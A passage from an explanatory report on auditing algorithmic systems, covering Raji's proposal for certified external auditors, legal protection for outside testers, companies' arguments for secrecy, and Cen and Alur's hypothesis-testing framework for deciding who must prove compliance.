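| Digital Services Act | Databases and algorithms | All relevant data, and the premises | Public data; non-public data for vetted researchers |
| White House accord | No new legal powers | Whatever the company agrees to | No right of access |

### Raji's proposal and protection for outside testers

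Deborah Raji, who led the paper on the fallacy of AI functionality, has proposed giving outsiders some of a regulator's access (Stanford HAI, *Radical Proposal*, 2021). A national incident reporting system would show which products most need an audit. An oversight board would certify auditors, set standards and supervise their work. Certified auditors could then get data through a regulator without having a contract with the company.

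Raji suggested the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for this role because it can already demand information from companies, keeps a database of incidents and has a process for vetting auditors. For the résumé screener, the regulator could respond to a pattern of complaints by obtaining scores from the vendor and performance ratings from employers, then letting a certified non-profit compare them. The company would have much less control over the questions than it has with a resident evaluator.

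The proposal depends on a regulator willing to use its powers. Certification could also keep out small groups that annoy powerful companies. Raji acknowledged that the field had no professional code or agreed standard for a thorough audit. A bad screening tool might also generate few incident reports, because rejected applicants rarely know that a tool made a mistake.

Auditors also need protection when they test a system without permission. Companies have used anti-hacking laws and civil suits to stop them, according to Raji. Auditors feared that the main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, would make it a crime to break a website's terms of service. Many websites' terms forbid fake accounts and automated data collection, which are common ways to test a website for discrimination.

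In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't make it a crime to break a website's terms of service for research. Two of the researchers who brought the case, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, wanted to test job websites with fictitious profiles, and later took part in the pymetrics audit. The Supreme Court narrowed the law further in 2021. But Farley and Lansang (2025), in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, report that auditors still saw legal risk as a barrier after these rulings. A company can also sue for breach of contract or close the researchers' accounts. To be useful, legal protection for good-faith testing would have to cover those responses too.

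### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to resist disclosure. Perlin said that at least ten other groups had developed software similar to TrueAllele, and a competitor that saw the program's code could copy years of work. A court can punish a leak, but the competitor would still have the knowledge. Records about job applicants or patients contain private information, and details of a model can help attackers. Cen and Alur therefore warn against giving auditors more access than they need. Some laws also limit what companies must disclose. California's privacy law, for example, doesn't require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments.

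The publisher of Idaho's assessment booklet raised another good objection, that if people know exactly how a test works, some will learn to beat it and the test will become less accurate. The same could happen with a fraud detector or a résumé screener.

These arguments are strong against publishing everything, but much weaker against letting a few people inspect it in confidence. Courts have long used protective orders to protect trade secrets in commercial lawsuits. STRmix's makers have had to open their code to defense experts and are still in business. By the company's count, 91 US laboratories were using the software in March 2025. Idaho showed that an agency can replace names before releasing data, though this takes work and may not protect people whose records are unusual.

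Protective orders can fail, and a small company could lose a lot from one leak. It therefore makes sense for auditors to ask first for the least sensitive material that would answer their question. For most functionality tests, that means scores and outcomes, which reveal little about how the software works. The secrecy of a vendor's source code doesn't justify refusing to share even those, though the vendor may still have to protect people's privacy.

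### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test when the auditor and the company disagree about how much access is enough. They describe a legal requirement as a function g of the system f, and the system complies if g(f) ≤ 0. Under the promise that the city's rent-subsidy tool will turn away at most 10% of qualifying households, g(f) is the true proportion of those households it turns away minus 0.10.

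The law must then set a null hypothesis, the position that stands unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. The null can be compliance, g(f) ≤ 0, which the auditor has to disprove, or non-compliance, g(f) > 0, which the city has to disprove. The law must also set a tolerance, the acceptable risk of wrongly rejecting the null. The table uses a tolerance of 5% and invented results.

| Who has to prove their case | Qualifying households checked | Wrongly turned away | Chance of a result at least this far from 10%, in the same direction, if the true rate is 10% | Outcome |
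|---|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor | 100 | 14 | 12% | Breach not proved |
| The auditor | 1,000 | 140 | Under 0.1% | Breach proved |
| The city | 100 | 6 | 12% | Compliance not proved |
| The city | 1,000 | 60 | Under 0.1% | Compliance proved |

In the top two rows, the tool falls short of the city's promise by the same margin, but the auditor can't prove the breach if the city releases only 100 records. A city with a bad tool therefore gains by releasing as few records as possible when the auditor has to prove a breach. If the city has to prove compliance instead, a city with a good tool gains by releasing more.

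New York's hiring law doesn't specify the null hypothesis for an audit. Cen and Alur point out that if the null hypothesis is that the employer complies, employers have a reason to provide little data. The law also requires a "statistically significant" audit, but a test can only reject a null hypothesis, not confirm it, so an auditor who starts by presuming that a tool is fair can't produce a statistically significant finding that it is.

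The same framework helps determine when an auditor should get more than query access. Once the law has fixed the requirement, the null hypothesis and the tolerance, a statistician can work out what evidence the test needs. To compare selection rates, the auditor needs a realistic set of applicants and the tool's decisions about them, but probably nothing from inside the model. To check whether a company has removed someone's data from a trained model, the auditor may need to know more about the model and its training. A company could then refuse access that wouldn't improve the test, but not access that the test can't succeed without.

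A law that presumed a hiring tool didn't work until its vendor showed otherwise would give vendors and employers a reason to collect performance ratings and share them with an auditor. It would also be expensive and heavily burden small vendors with few customers, so it would be easiest to defend where mistakes do serious harm.

Cen and Alur acknowledge that the method has limits. An auditor who tests many things is likely to get false alarms. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a compliant system has a 64% chance of failing at least one. A test of the whole system also doesn't reveal whether it made a mistake about a particular person. Even if SAS had proved that 95% of its scores were correct, a Houston teacher would still have needed a way to find out whether hers was wrong.
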